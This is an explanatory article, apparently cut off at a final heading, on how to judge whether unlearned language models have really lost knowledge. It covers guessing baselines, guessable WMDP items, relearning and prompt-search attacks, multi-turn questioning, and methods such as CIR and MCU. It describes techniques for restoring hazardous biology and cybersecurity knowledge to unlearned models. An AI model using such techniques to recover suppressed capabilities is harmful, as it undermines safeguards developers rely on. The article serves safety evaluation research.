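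The Bureau adopted a relaxed form of differential privacy for the 2020 census, and its choice of privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, was immediately controversial. Muralidhar and Ruggles recount that the Bureau began with an $\varepsilon$ of 4.2, which allows even odds to shift to 67 to 1. Users complained that the resulting trial data were too inaccurate, and the Bureau raised $\varepsilon$ in stages to 39.91 for data on individuals. The odds could then in theory shift to more than 200 quadrillion to one, which is no meaningful limit. The published data still had oddities such as blocks with children but no adults, and Muralidhar and Ruggles conclude that the Bureau achieved neither privacy nor accuracy.

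$\varepsilon$ sets a ceiling on what an attacker could learn, and actual attacks may fall far short of it. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 answers and repeated their attack, the rebuilt records matched the real ones only 36.6 percent of the time with age in bands, down from 91.9 percent. For the narrowest group, the share of correct matches dropped from 95 percent to about 22 percent, roughly what proportional guessing achieves. Swapping half of all households would have left that share above 76 percent. At these settings, the evidence of protection comes mainly from this experiment, which can't rule out attacks that no one has thought to try.

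## How can a tester tell recovered knowledge from a good guess?

If a model has unlearned a subject and its test score rises after an intervention, the knowledge may have come back. But the model may also have guessed well, got used to the style of the test, picked up the answers from the intervention, or improved at everything. To rule out these other explanations, a tester needs to know what a model without the knowledge would have scored. The Census Bureau's reconstruction raised a similar problem, since much of its success looked less impressive when compared with a simple guess.

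### Forget quality and recovery rate

Qian and colleagues measure how well unlearning has worked by its forget quality:

$$FQ = 1 - \frac{A_{after}}{A_{before}}$$

Here $A_{before}$ and $A_{after}$ are the shares of questions that the model gets right before and after unlearning. Suppose a quiz has 100 questions about an imaginary kingdom, each with four options. The original model gets 80 right and the unlearned model gets 30, so the forget quality is 1 − 30/80, or 62.5 percent. That is close to the maximum expected from ignorance alone, because a model with no knowledge of the kingdom would get about 25 right by chance, for a forget quality of about 69 percent. To reach 100 percent, the model would have to get every question wrong, which it can do reliably only if it can identify the right answers and avoid them.

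The recovery rate measures how much removed knowledge comes back, and researchers calculate it in different ways. Suppose an unlearned model answers 60 questions correctly after retraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divide that score by the original model's score after the same retraining. If the original still answers 80 correctly, the recovery rate is 75 percent. Qian and colleagues count only the answers the model had forgotten. If it forgot 50 of its original 80 correct answers and retraining restores 30 of them, the rate is 60 percent.

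Guessing inflates both rates. A model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of about 31 percent on Deeb and Roger's definition (25/80) and would "recover" about a quarter of the forgotten answers on the other. Subtracting the 25 lucky guesses from both scores in Deeb and Roger's formula gives 35/55, or 64 percent. This correction matters more when the original model was weak. If the original model got only 50 answers right, guessing alone would produce a recovery rate of 50 percent.

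### Questions that give away their answers

Chance is also too low a baseline for some tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When they gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored 55, 51 and 50 percent. All three models were right on 405 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20.

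When a model picks the right answers without seeing the questions, some of its success may reflect real knowledge. If a test's options are "Whales are fish", "Whales lay eggs", "Whales live only in lakes" and "Whales breathe air and feed their young on milk", someone who can't see the question can still pick the last one because it is the longest or because it is the only true statement. Either way, the right answer doesn't show that the person could have answered the question without seeing the options.

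O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, leaving a "robust" set of 868. Their ordinary model scored 73 percent on the removed questions and 43 percent on the robust ones. A model trained on heavily filtered data scored 49 and 35 percent. So even a model that lacked much of the subject knowledge scored nearly twice the chance level on the easily guessed questions.

They also made a version of the test in which the model doesn't see the answer options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, adjusts for length (longer text is usually less probable as a whole), and takes the highest. This doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so the team dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076. The model can no longer compare the options, though it may still favour an answer that merely sounds right.

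WMDP comes with documents for developers to use as the forget set, and a lower score is supposed to show that the model has lost what it learned from them. In the cybersecurity part, however, the documents may not cover most of the questions. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, finds a keyword from the correct answer somewhere in the documents for only 46 percent of the 1,987 questions, and many of those matches are coincidences. For example, one match depends on the word "address", which means a network address in the document and a location in memory in the question. Only one of the five matches the paper examines involves related knowledge. The paper estimates that the documents cover 10 to 15 percent of the questions, though five examples are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the estimate is even roughly right, a large fall in the cybersecurity score mostly reflects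 general damage to the model's grasp of computing.

### When the test teaches the answer

Many tests of unlearning train the model a little more or search for a prompt that helps it, and either can add information. For *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in TOFU. They trained a small model, released before TOFU existed, on some of the questions. Its score also rose on questions it had not seen, even though facts about one invented author should not help with another. In an unlearned model, the same rise could have been mistaken for recovered knowledge.

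A prompt can carry a surprising amount of information too. One kind of attack uses an automated search to find a string of 100 word fragments that improves the model's answers when placed before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 fragments, Feng and colleagues calculate, the string can hold about

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Specifying the correct answers to 55 percent of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. The string can hold that much, so it could contain all the answers it seems to recover, though this doesn't prove that it does. In a further experiment, a copy of a model had memorised the test, and a string made using that copy raised the original model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The original model had never gone through unlearning, so it had no suppressed knowledge to restore.

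Even training on false information can raise a model's score. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on biology documents that another language model had rewritten to contain errors. They expected the scores to fall, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at spotting likely answers.

Familiarity with multiple-choice tests seems to matter less. The same team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, with hazardous biology screened out, and both gained only about two points on the robust set. Inexperience with the format therefore wasn't the main reason for the filtered model's low score.

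### Facts that give no help with each other

Deeb and Roger designed a test in which the retraining can't supply the answers. The developer tries to remove a set of facts from the model, and the tester divides those facts at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. The tester retrains the model on $T$ and asks it about $V$. Retraining on $T$ may undo a general tendency to withhold or scramble answers, but if the facts are independent, it teaches the model nothing about $V$. Any real improvement on $V$ must then come from information that was still in the weights.

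They define complete removal in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the right answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model's weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. The model that gets every question about the imaginary kingdom wrong does not meet the definition, because its mistakes reveal something about the answers.

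Independent facts are hard to find. Deeb and Roger used the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and randomly generated birthdays. They also cut the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785 by removing questions that tested a skill or too closely resembled another question. To check the birthdays, they took a model that had never seen any of them and trained it on $T$. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2 percent, compared with 25 percent by chance. Picking the best of several attempts probably accounts for some of the difference.

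This design can easily go wrong, as it did in an early version of the birthday data. A few names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the unlearned information. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger replaced them. Retraining then could no longer recover most of the birthdays for two of the three unlearning methods.

A poor score on $V$ doesn't prove removal either, because a model might still store the facts, each hidden separately, so that exposing some doesn't expose the rest. A reader of Roger's essay on the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, objected that removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a "hole" of just that shape, which a little training on the subject would quickly fill. Roger replied that if the hole is that informative, someone could probably extract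 the missing information from it anyway.

### Reading the recovered answers

Multiple-choice scores usually depend only on which letter the model assigns the highest probability. Feng and colleagues used the prompt attack on an unlearned model, which scored 53.9 percent on WMDP biology by this measure but only 26.3 percent when it had to write out its answers.

A small study posted on an online forum in 2026 looked at what models write when their scores recover. It used six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, each made with a different method. Intervening on the model's internal signals raised the WMDP biology score from 28 to 54 percent for the RMU version and from 34 to 58 percent for a version made with a variant of RMU. The original model scored 73 percent. The author then read a sample of the changed answers and counted a recovery as genuine if the model's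 reasoning supported the right answer. Only 40 percent of the sampled answers met this standard for the RMU version, and 47 percent for the variant. In the others, the explanation contradicted the chosen answer, failed to support it or made no sense.

The intervention did not cause all of this. On questions that the same models had answered correctly throughout, only 63 and 60 percent of the answers passed, so unlearning itself had probably damaged their ability to explain things. These percentages are rough because the samples were small, one person read the answers, and all six versions came from the same model. The NPO version is a clearer warning, because its score rose from 27 to 56 percent even though it wrote incoherent text whatever the question.

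### When a low score hides knowledge

The opposite mistake is to conclude that knowledge has gone because the model doesn't give it in one answer. Most tests make the model choose the most probable continuation at every step. Chatbots usually choose partly at random, so asking again can produce a different answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers. If each answer is simply right or wrong and has a probability $p$ of being right, this is

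$$\text{leak@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An answer that appears only 2 percent of the time will usually not appear in a single test, but it has a 92 percent chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts.

Guesses also get more chances to be right, so the comparison with a model that never learned the facts is essential. These are their results on TOFU:

| Percentage of questions with at least one right answer | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
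|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| Unlearned with the researchers' own method | 0.1 | 4.1 |

The NPO model retains some knowledge, but its score of 74.5 is only about 12 points higher than a model without that knowledge would get. One question in a test on news articles was which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model never trained on the article still gave the right number, 669, at least once in 64 attempts.

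The researchers' own method repeatedly samples the model's answers and trains it not to give the revealing ones. The trained model scores far below one that never saw the facts, even though it still does well on the other authors. It may have learned to avoid the right answers, which would be useful protection but wouldn't meet Deeb and Roger's definition of removal.

Indirect questions can reveal knowledge too. One method tested by Qian and colleagues had a forget quality of 59 percent on direct questions but only 28 percent on questions that required reasoning backwards from something false. Another method had a forget quality of −55 percent on questions that applied a general rule to a particular case, so the model answered more of them correctly after unlearning than before.

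A low recovery rate can also be misleading. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained eleven unlearned versions of one model. Three gained almost nothing because unlearning had hardly changed them, so they had little to recover. Another three gained at most 1.2 percentage points because unlearning had wrecked the whole model. To detect such cases, the researchers test the forgotten subject, neighbouring subjects that the model should have kept, and general material.

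### What to ask about a recovery figure

Even a genuine rise in a model's WMDP score is weak evidence of how much the model could help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark's biology questions measure factual knowledge, while real misuse may also require skills such as interpreting images and using tools. Recognising the right answer among four is also easier than producing it unaided. But Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a model can choose the wrong letter and still reveal hazardous information in its explanation.

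To judge only whether knowledge has returned, a reader should ask what a model that never had it would score after the same treatment, and whether the treatment could have supplied the answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that testers set and publish a limit on how much information an attack may add. A control task on knowledge the model was supposed to keep shows whether the model has improved in general.

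The forum study also trained its six unlearned versions on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. One version, made with RMU, improved its biology score from 28 to 70 percent, far above both chance and the 46 percent a model can get by always choosing the longest answer, while its MMLU score fell from 63 to 59. That is good evidence of recovery. Another, made with gradient ascent and a retain term, improved from 26 to 54 percent in biology, but its MMLU score also rose, from 25 to 55. It had been guessing on every subject before the training, so its low biology score then was no evidence that it had forgotten biology in particular.

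## Is the removed knowledge still in the weights?

When a model stops answering questions about a subject, unlearning may have erased the facts from its weights, or it may have hidden them, leaving them in place but stopping the model from using them. Someone who wants erased facts back has to find them elsewhere and teach them to the model again. Hidden facts come back as soon as someone removes the obstruction, even if that person never knew them.

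Deeb and Roger's test uses independent facts, which can't be inferred from one another. If an unlearned model relearns 80 people's birthdays and can then also give the birthdays of 20 other people, those 20 were still in the weights. Once the tester has ruled out lucky guesses and leaks from the test itself, any knowledge that returns faster or more fully than the new information could explain was already there.

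The test can show that a fact is still in the weights, but not that it is gone. A developer could in principle train a model to reveal a fact only after a secret password. Nobody without the password would recover the fact, but the weights would still contain it.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that, for safety purposes, unlearning has failed if there is even one way to restore substantial accuracy without teaching the model the subject again. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require erasure, since a model would also be safe if nobody could reach the knowledge hidden in it. But nobody can test every way of reaching it, so developers tend to overestimate how well they have hidden it.

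### Changing the wording

Cues are the simplest method to try because they don't change the weights. Any correct answer then comes from the weights, the cue itself or a lucky guess.

In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested four open-weight models trained to forget either the Harry Potter novels or the public records of US senators from 2000 to 2010. They compared two unlearning methods. One, called WHP after an earlier paper on forgetting Harry Potter, retrains the model to give generic continuations in place of specific facts. The other is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on the retain set. The researchers asked the models 300 questions on each subject, first plainly and then reworded as an emotional appeal, a logical argument or an appeal to authority. Three language models, calibrated against human judges, rated how much of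 each answer was correct.

Appeals to authority raised recall in 14 of the 16 combinations of subject, model and unlearning method, and lowered it in the other two. For example, they raised Llama-3.1-8B's recall of the Harry Potter novels from 16 to 33 percent after gradient ascent, but lowered Llama-2-13B's from 23.7 to 18.3 percent after WHP.

Shah and colleagues explain their results through knowledge entanglement, meaning how closely a fact is connected to the rest of what the model learned. For each subject, they drew a network that links people, places and things mentioned together. The Harry Potter network has 1,296 of these and 35,922 links. A prompt $x$ then gets the score

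$$\sum_{n \in x} f(n) \times 0.85^{h(n)}$$

where $f(n)$ is the number of times the prompt names $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest main character. A prompt that names Harry once, and also names someone two links away from any main character, scores $1 + 0.85^2 \approx 1.72$.

Before unlearning, the models did better on prompts with higher scores, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlation weakened to 0.16 to 0.33 after WHP and became negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, after gradient ascent. Shah and colleagues conclude that WHP suppresses the model's answers but leaves the connections between facts intact, while gradient ascent damages the weights that well-connected facts share.

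Some of their other results fit this explanation poorly. Appeals to authority raised recall after gradient ascent in all eight cases, by 5 to 17 points, although they had the highest average entanglement scores of the four framings and so should have lowered it. The researchers also rewrote some prompts to raise or lower their scores. Before the rewriting, recall after gradient ascent was 37 percent on the high-scoring prompts and 13 percent on the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what a negative correlation would suggest.

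A more basic problem is that rewriting a prompt to raise its score adds facts, because it means naming more people and places. One rewrite took a vague sentence about a character casting a spell and added the name of the spell, two companions, the place and the battle. A model that only repeats these details may get credit for remembering them. The study is good evidence that asking one plain question per fact can understate what an unlearned model will produce, but weak evidence that the facts were still in the weights.

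### Asking again

A tester can supply much less information by telling the model only that its answer is wrong. If a model is guessing among four equally likely options, identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information. Ruling out one wrong option supplies only $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.42 bits. A guessing model gets 25 percent right on its first try. If it guesses again among the other three options whenever it was wrong, its total rises to 25 + 75/3 = 50 percent. A score well above 50 percent therefore needs another explanation, such as knowledge in the weights.

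In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) ran this test on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, using the WMDP biology questions. They also tried asking the model to reconsider its answer without telling it whether the answer was right. The table gives results for four of the Llama models. The gradient ascent and NPO versions both include a retain term.

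| Percentage correct on WMDP biology | First answer | After a request to reconsider | After a wrong first answer is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Original model | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7 | 48.0 | 75.3 |
| NPO | 25.4 | 52.8 | 70.9 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 53.8 |

The NPO model's score doubled after a request to reconsider that gave no information about biology or its first answer. The same request slightly lowered the original model's score, so reconsidering doesn't generally help. Zephyr-7B gained much less from reconsidering, reaching at most 37 percent, but its gradient ascent and NPO versions scored between 63 and 72 percent once a wrong first answer was ruled out.

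However, unlearning had damaged these models on every subject. The gradient ascent and NPO models scored between 23 and 30 percent on MMLU, while the originals scored 55 to 57. So the second question may have restored a general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Pan and Wang could have checked this by running the same two rounds on MMLU. A model can also guess the answers to WMDP's biology questions more often than chance would predict. But a general ability to answer questions doesn't supply facts about biology, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, and the low first scores were poor evidence that the models had forgotten it.

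RMU held up much better. Pan and Wang suspect that RMU makes the model rigid, because the Llama version changed its answer only 18 percent of the time when told it was wrong, while the original model nearly always did. Rigidity can't be the whole explanation, since the RMU model barely beat chance even when it had to choose a different answer.

Pan and Wang also tested the models with questions that followed earlier conversation. For the Llama versions, this raised biology scores by at most about eight points, and conversation about sociology helped as much as conversation about biology. The RMU models behaved differently. After a conversation about biology, the Llama version's MMLU score fell from 55 to 23 percent, so the presence of biology made it do badly on other subjects too. One would expect this drop from a method that scrambles the model's internal signals whenever biology comes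 up, but not from a model that had never read about biology.

Stronger unlearning reduced all these recoveries, but it also made the models stop revising their answers. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and two fairly small models, so it doesn't show how much hazardous detail the models would write in an ordinary conversation.

### A little more training

Relearning is an older test. Deeb and Roger trace it to work from 2020 that counted how many steps of further training a model needed before it could do the forgotten task again. A short relearning time suggests hidden knowledge, but nobody could say how short it had to be. Training on the forget set itself is even harder to interpret, because any model can learn a subject from texts about it. Li and colleagues reported that such training restored the capabilities RMU had removed.

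In 2024 several teams therefore trained unlearned models on text that could not have taught them the missing facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues found in *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks* that a small amount of loosely related public text was enough to restore the knowledge. For example, after training on general articles about the Harry Potter books, an unlearned model reproduced passages from the novels word for word. The articles don't contain those passages, so the model must have kept them. Loosely related public text also restored hazardous knowledge.

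Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning is any better than teaching a model to refuse. They took versions of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU and NPO and trained a third version to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. They then trained all three a little more on harmless text from the retain set, which covers related material but excludes the hazardous facts. They also tried to read the answers directly from the model's intermediate layers. The original model scored 64.4 percent.

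| Percentage correct on WMDP biology | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt at recovery | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After light training on harmless text | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Best score read from any layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

The RMU model recovered more than the refusal-trained model did, and the NPO model only slightly less. MMLU scores dropped by less than two points in the process. With more of the same harmless text, all three models recovered fully. Changing only the RMU model's internal signals, and none of its weights, raised its score to 64.7 percent, as high as the original model's. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning and refusal training fail in much the same way, because both mostly obscure knowledge.

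The main evidence that unlearning differs from refusal training is the last row of the table. Unlearning left much less of the answer readable inside the model, and with RMU almost nothing was readable in any layer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* conjectures that unlearning methods suppress the model's outputs while its internal representations keep the knowledge. This may be true of refusal training and perhaps NPO, but RMU scrambles the signal and seems to leave nothing to read, even though the weights that could have produced the answer remain. For the same reason, Deeb and Roger warn that finding nothing in a model's activations can't establish that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

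They ran their own test mainly on Llama-3-8B, removing knowledge with RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in the original training, the model with knowledge removed always reached, after retraining, at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

Correcting for lucky guesses would lower that figure, but most of the knowledge would still have survived. If the original model scored 60 percent, for example, the corrected figure would be about 80 percent. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. On a set of questions about the years of historical events, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

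They also checked that their test can detect knowledge that is certainly still in the weights. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The first half still contained what it had learned, but the model's accuracy on the "forgotten" birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent. Retraining on some of those birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83 percent.

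Facts that a model learns late can be harder to recover after unlearning. In the main experiment, two of the three methods largely withstood retraining on random birthdays, which the model had learned in extra training. Deeb and Roger suspect that such training changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easy to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which also rely on newly taught facts, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from the original training.

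Most of these studies lack a comparison with a model that never saw the forgotten material and went through the same further training. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted* with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. After unlearning, the classifiers recognised about 50 percent of the forgotten images. Further training on the retained images alone raised this to nearly 100 percent for a wide range of unlearning methods. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50 percent. The retained images therefore couldn't have taught the classifiers to recognise the forgotten ones, and the knowledge must have survived unlearning. The result matches what researchers found in language models, although these are very different systems.

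By 2026 there was little doubt that unlearned language models can recover forgotten knowledge after modest further training. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) lists seven earlier papers that found this. Researchers had mostly moved on to asking why it happens and whether a better method could prevent it.

### Why the knowledge survives

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that unlearning adds one shared inhibitor, a mechanism that responds to the subject and suppresses the model's answers about it. Further training on any part of the subject teaches the model to answer again, which disables the inhibitor, so the model can also answer questions about the rest of the subject.

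Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, think that unlearning mostly changes things other than the knowledge it is meant to remove. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening that fact, but also by weakening the model's representation of what a capital is, or its tendency to give an answer after "is". To see how much of the change was specific to Paris, they compared the weight changes for different facts. The update that weakened "Paris" also weakened the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84 percent as strongly.

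Unlearning damages general concepts that also occur in harmless text, but it barely touches the specific fact. Further training on harmless text repairs those concepts, which makes the fact usable again. This would explain why loosely related text is enough to recover it.

It also predicts that forgetting will last if it does no general damage. Sondej and Yang checked this in 50 unlearning runs, measuring damage by the rise in the model's loss, or prediction error, on the retain set. Forgetting that happened before the loss rose by 0.1 percent generally survived later training, while forgetting after that point was usually reversible. They found this threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models.

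*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mathematical version of a similar idea. A layer's activations can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Over many texts, these points spread out much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, finds these directions and ranks them by how much the points vary along them. The top few, called dominant components, tend to reflect what many texts have in common, while the rest, called minor components, reflect more of what is particular to each text.

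Xiao and colleagues measured how unlearning changed Llama-3.1-8B's activations along each direction, and how much of each change further training undid. Most of the change was in the dominant components, where relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of it. Changes in the minor components lasted much better. They also derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning undoes:

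$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, $T$ is the amount of further training and $c$ is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, relearning that undoes 90 percent of the change along the first undoes only about 2 percent along the second. The derivation assumes that the model responds linearly to small weight changes and that the relearning text shares its dominant directions with the forgotten material.

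Siddiqui and colleagues found that their image classifiers' resistance to relearning depended on how far unlearning had moved the weights from their original values, and on whether every model on a straight line between the original and unlearned weights works well. *Distance Is Not Enough* replies that total distance is an inadequate guide for language models, and that it matters more which weights move. That is plausible, because a developer could move thousands of weights unrelated to a fact without removing the fact.

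These explanations are largely compatible. A shared inhibitor could well consist of changes to general concepts, and general concepts are likely to show up as dominant components. Each explanation has also led its proponents to a new unlearning method, whose results give some indication of how good the explanation is.

### Methods built to resist relearning

Layered unlearning, the method that Qian and Suriyakumar's team derived from the inhibitor idea, is meant to create several inhibitors instead of one. The developer splits the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and trains the model first to forget A while keeping B and C, then to forget A and B while keeping C, and finally to forget all three. Forgetting A while keeping B and C requires an inhibitor that affects only A. Later retraining on C should then disable the last inhibitor but leave the earlier ones working.

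With RMU on the WMDP questions, layering protected the first part, A, against retraining on the last part, C, but not the reverse. After retraining on C, accuracy on A was 43 percent with ordinary RMU and 26 percent, close to chance, with the layered version. After retraining on A, accuracy on C was 45 percent with ordinary RMU and 50 percent with the layered version. A layered version of a method related to NPO gave protection in both directions, but it was weaker.

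The protection also depended on the kind of retraining. The figures above come from retraining on multiple-choice questions. When Qian and colleagues instead retrained the layered RMU model on ordinary text about C, its accuracy on A reached 36 percent, compared with 50 percent for ordinary RMU. They tested the method on only one language model, Zephyr-7B, and did not try retraining on unrelated text, which had been enough to undo other methods. The method also needs careful tuning at every stage, and the parts become harder for the model to keep separate as their number grows.

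Siddiqui and colleagues used their finding about weights to design a family of methods called weight-space regularisation, which add a term to the unlearning objective. The term favours the properties they had linked to resistance, such as a greater distance from the original weights. In their image classifiers, these methods resisted relearning better than any earlier ones. The experiments don't show that the approach works for facts in a language model, and the objection in *Distance Is Not Enough* gives some reason to doubt that distance alone would be enough.

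Sondej and Yang developed collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) to try to avoid disrupting general concepts. Before each weight update, CIR finds the most common directions across the training texts, both in the model's activations and in the error signals sent back through the model during training. It removes those directions and calculates the update from what is left, which should be specific to the unwanted facts. They combine CIR with MLP breaking, a method related to circuit breaking that acts on the output of the feed-forward layers.

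They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, and compared it with circuit breaking and with gradient ascent plus a retain term. Following Deeb and Roger's design, they retrained each model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. After this retraining, CIR lowered biology accuracy 80 times as much as the better of the two older methods, and cybersecurity accuracy 30 times as much. These multiples are less impressive than they sound, because the older methods barely lowered accuracy at all. The original model is only about 40 points above chance in biology, so the better older method lowered accuracy there by half a point at most.

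Xiao and colleagues retested CIR and also tested their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU). MCU removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating how much the model still has to forget, so that unlearning acts on the minor ones. The table gives the accuracy they report after unlearning and then after retraining on the other facts.

| Percentage correct, after unlearning → after relearning | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
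|---|---|---|
| Original model (no unlearning) | 64.0 | 57.6 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 29.1 → 57.5 | 26.0 → 52.0 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU does little by itself on these questions, but combined with CIR it brings biology accuracy after relearning almost down to chance. The models with CIR scored between 64.5 and 65.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.1 for the original. Xiao and colleagues found that adding MCU to CIR also helped with two models from other families, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

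This is the best evidence so far that unlearning can remove at least some facts so that later training doesn't restore them. It also supports the view that earlier methods failed because they changed what many texts share. Xiao and colleagues tested that view more directly by removing the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead of the dominant ones. Removing the dominant ones worked best. After relearning, accuracy in cybersecurity was 31.6 percent, compared with 36.9 and 37.6 percent for the other two. In biology the difference was only about three points.

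Small differences like that may be noise. Sondej and Yang measured accuracy on a fifth of 112 biology questions, or about 22, so a single question is worth more than four points. Xiao and colleagues used similarly filtered sets. Their biology results also depended on how many directions MCU removed. Accuracy after relearning was 36.7 percent with two directions removed, which was worse than without MCU, and 24.3 percent with four. The guessable questions in WMDP may also make the methods look less robust than they are. In cybersecurity, Sondej and Yang found that when relearning raised accuracy on a question, the right answer was often the longest option.

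These tests mainly cover one route to recovery. Xiao and colleagues leave prompt-based attacks and quantisation for future work. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and it can bring back forgotten knowledge.

The methods may also be too precise for some purposes. Unlike RMU, CIR is designed not to affect the rest of a subject, and Sondej and Yang gave it three sentences for every fact to be removed. Even ordinary unlearning may not transfer well between languages. When they compared weight changes for the sentence about Paris, the English update weakened the German version 54 percent as much as the English one, the Russian version 16 percent as much and the Portuguese version only 4 percent. A developer may therefore have to remove the same fact in many languages.

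Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than they tried to unlearn. Existing text collections for unlearning consist mostly of harmless material, so experts would have to write out the hazardous facts one by one. Publishing that list would be dangerous, but without it outside researchers would find it hard to check whether the unlearning had worked.

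## Can a removed fact be deduced from the facts left in?

Even if an unlearning method erased a fact from the weights so completely that further training on other material could not bring it back, the fact might still follow from others that the developer had good reason to keep. A user could ask the model for those facts and deduce the removed one, or ask an indirect question and let the model deduce it.

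### Which facts have to go

Wu and colleagues call the unlearning of a fact $k$ deep if $k$ is neither among the facts left in the model nor deducible from them. Formally, $k$ must be missing from the deductive closure $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$, where $K$ is the model's knowledge, $U$ is the set of facts that unlearning removes, and $R$ is the set of rules for deducing new facts. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Building the closure means applying every rule to the remaining facts, adding the conclusions, and repeating until no new facts appear.

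*Making LLMs Truly Forget* has an example from the Harry Potter novels. Suppose a model holds three facts:

- $a$: Arthur is Ron's father
- $b$: Arthur is Ginny's father
- $k$: Ron and Ginny are siblings

There is one rule:

$$(X, \text{father of}, Y) \wedge (X, \text{father of}, Z) \rightarrow (Y, \text{sibling of}, Z)$$

If the developer removes only $k$, it can still be deduced, because the closure of $\{a, b\}$ is $\{a, b, k\}$. Removing either $a$ or $b$ along with $k$ prevents this, because the rule needs both. Wu and colleagues call sets like $\{k, a\}$ and $\{k, b\}$ minimal, because restoring any part of them makes $k$ deducible again.

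The novels also name Molly as the mother of both children. With a matching rule about mothers, the developer has to remove $k$ along with one of the two facts about Arthur and one of the two about Molly, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 minimal sets. Ten independent pairs of supporting facts would give $2^{10}$ = 1,024 sets. Comparing an unlearned model with every minimal set can therefore be computationally very hard, and Wu and colleagues use a randomised search that finds some of them.

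### A test on invented families

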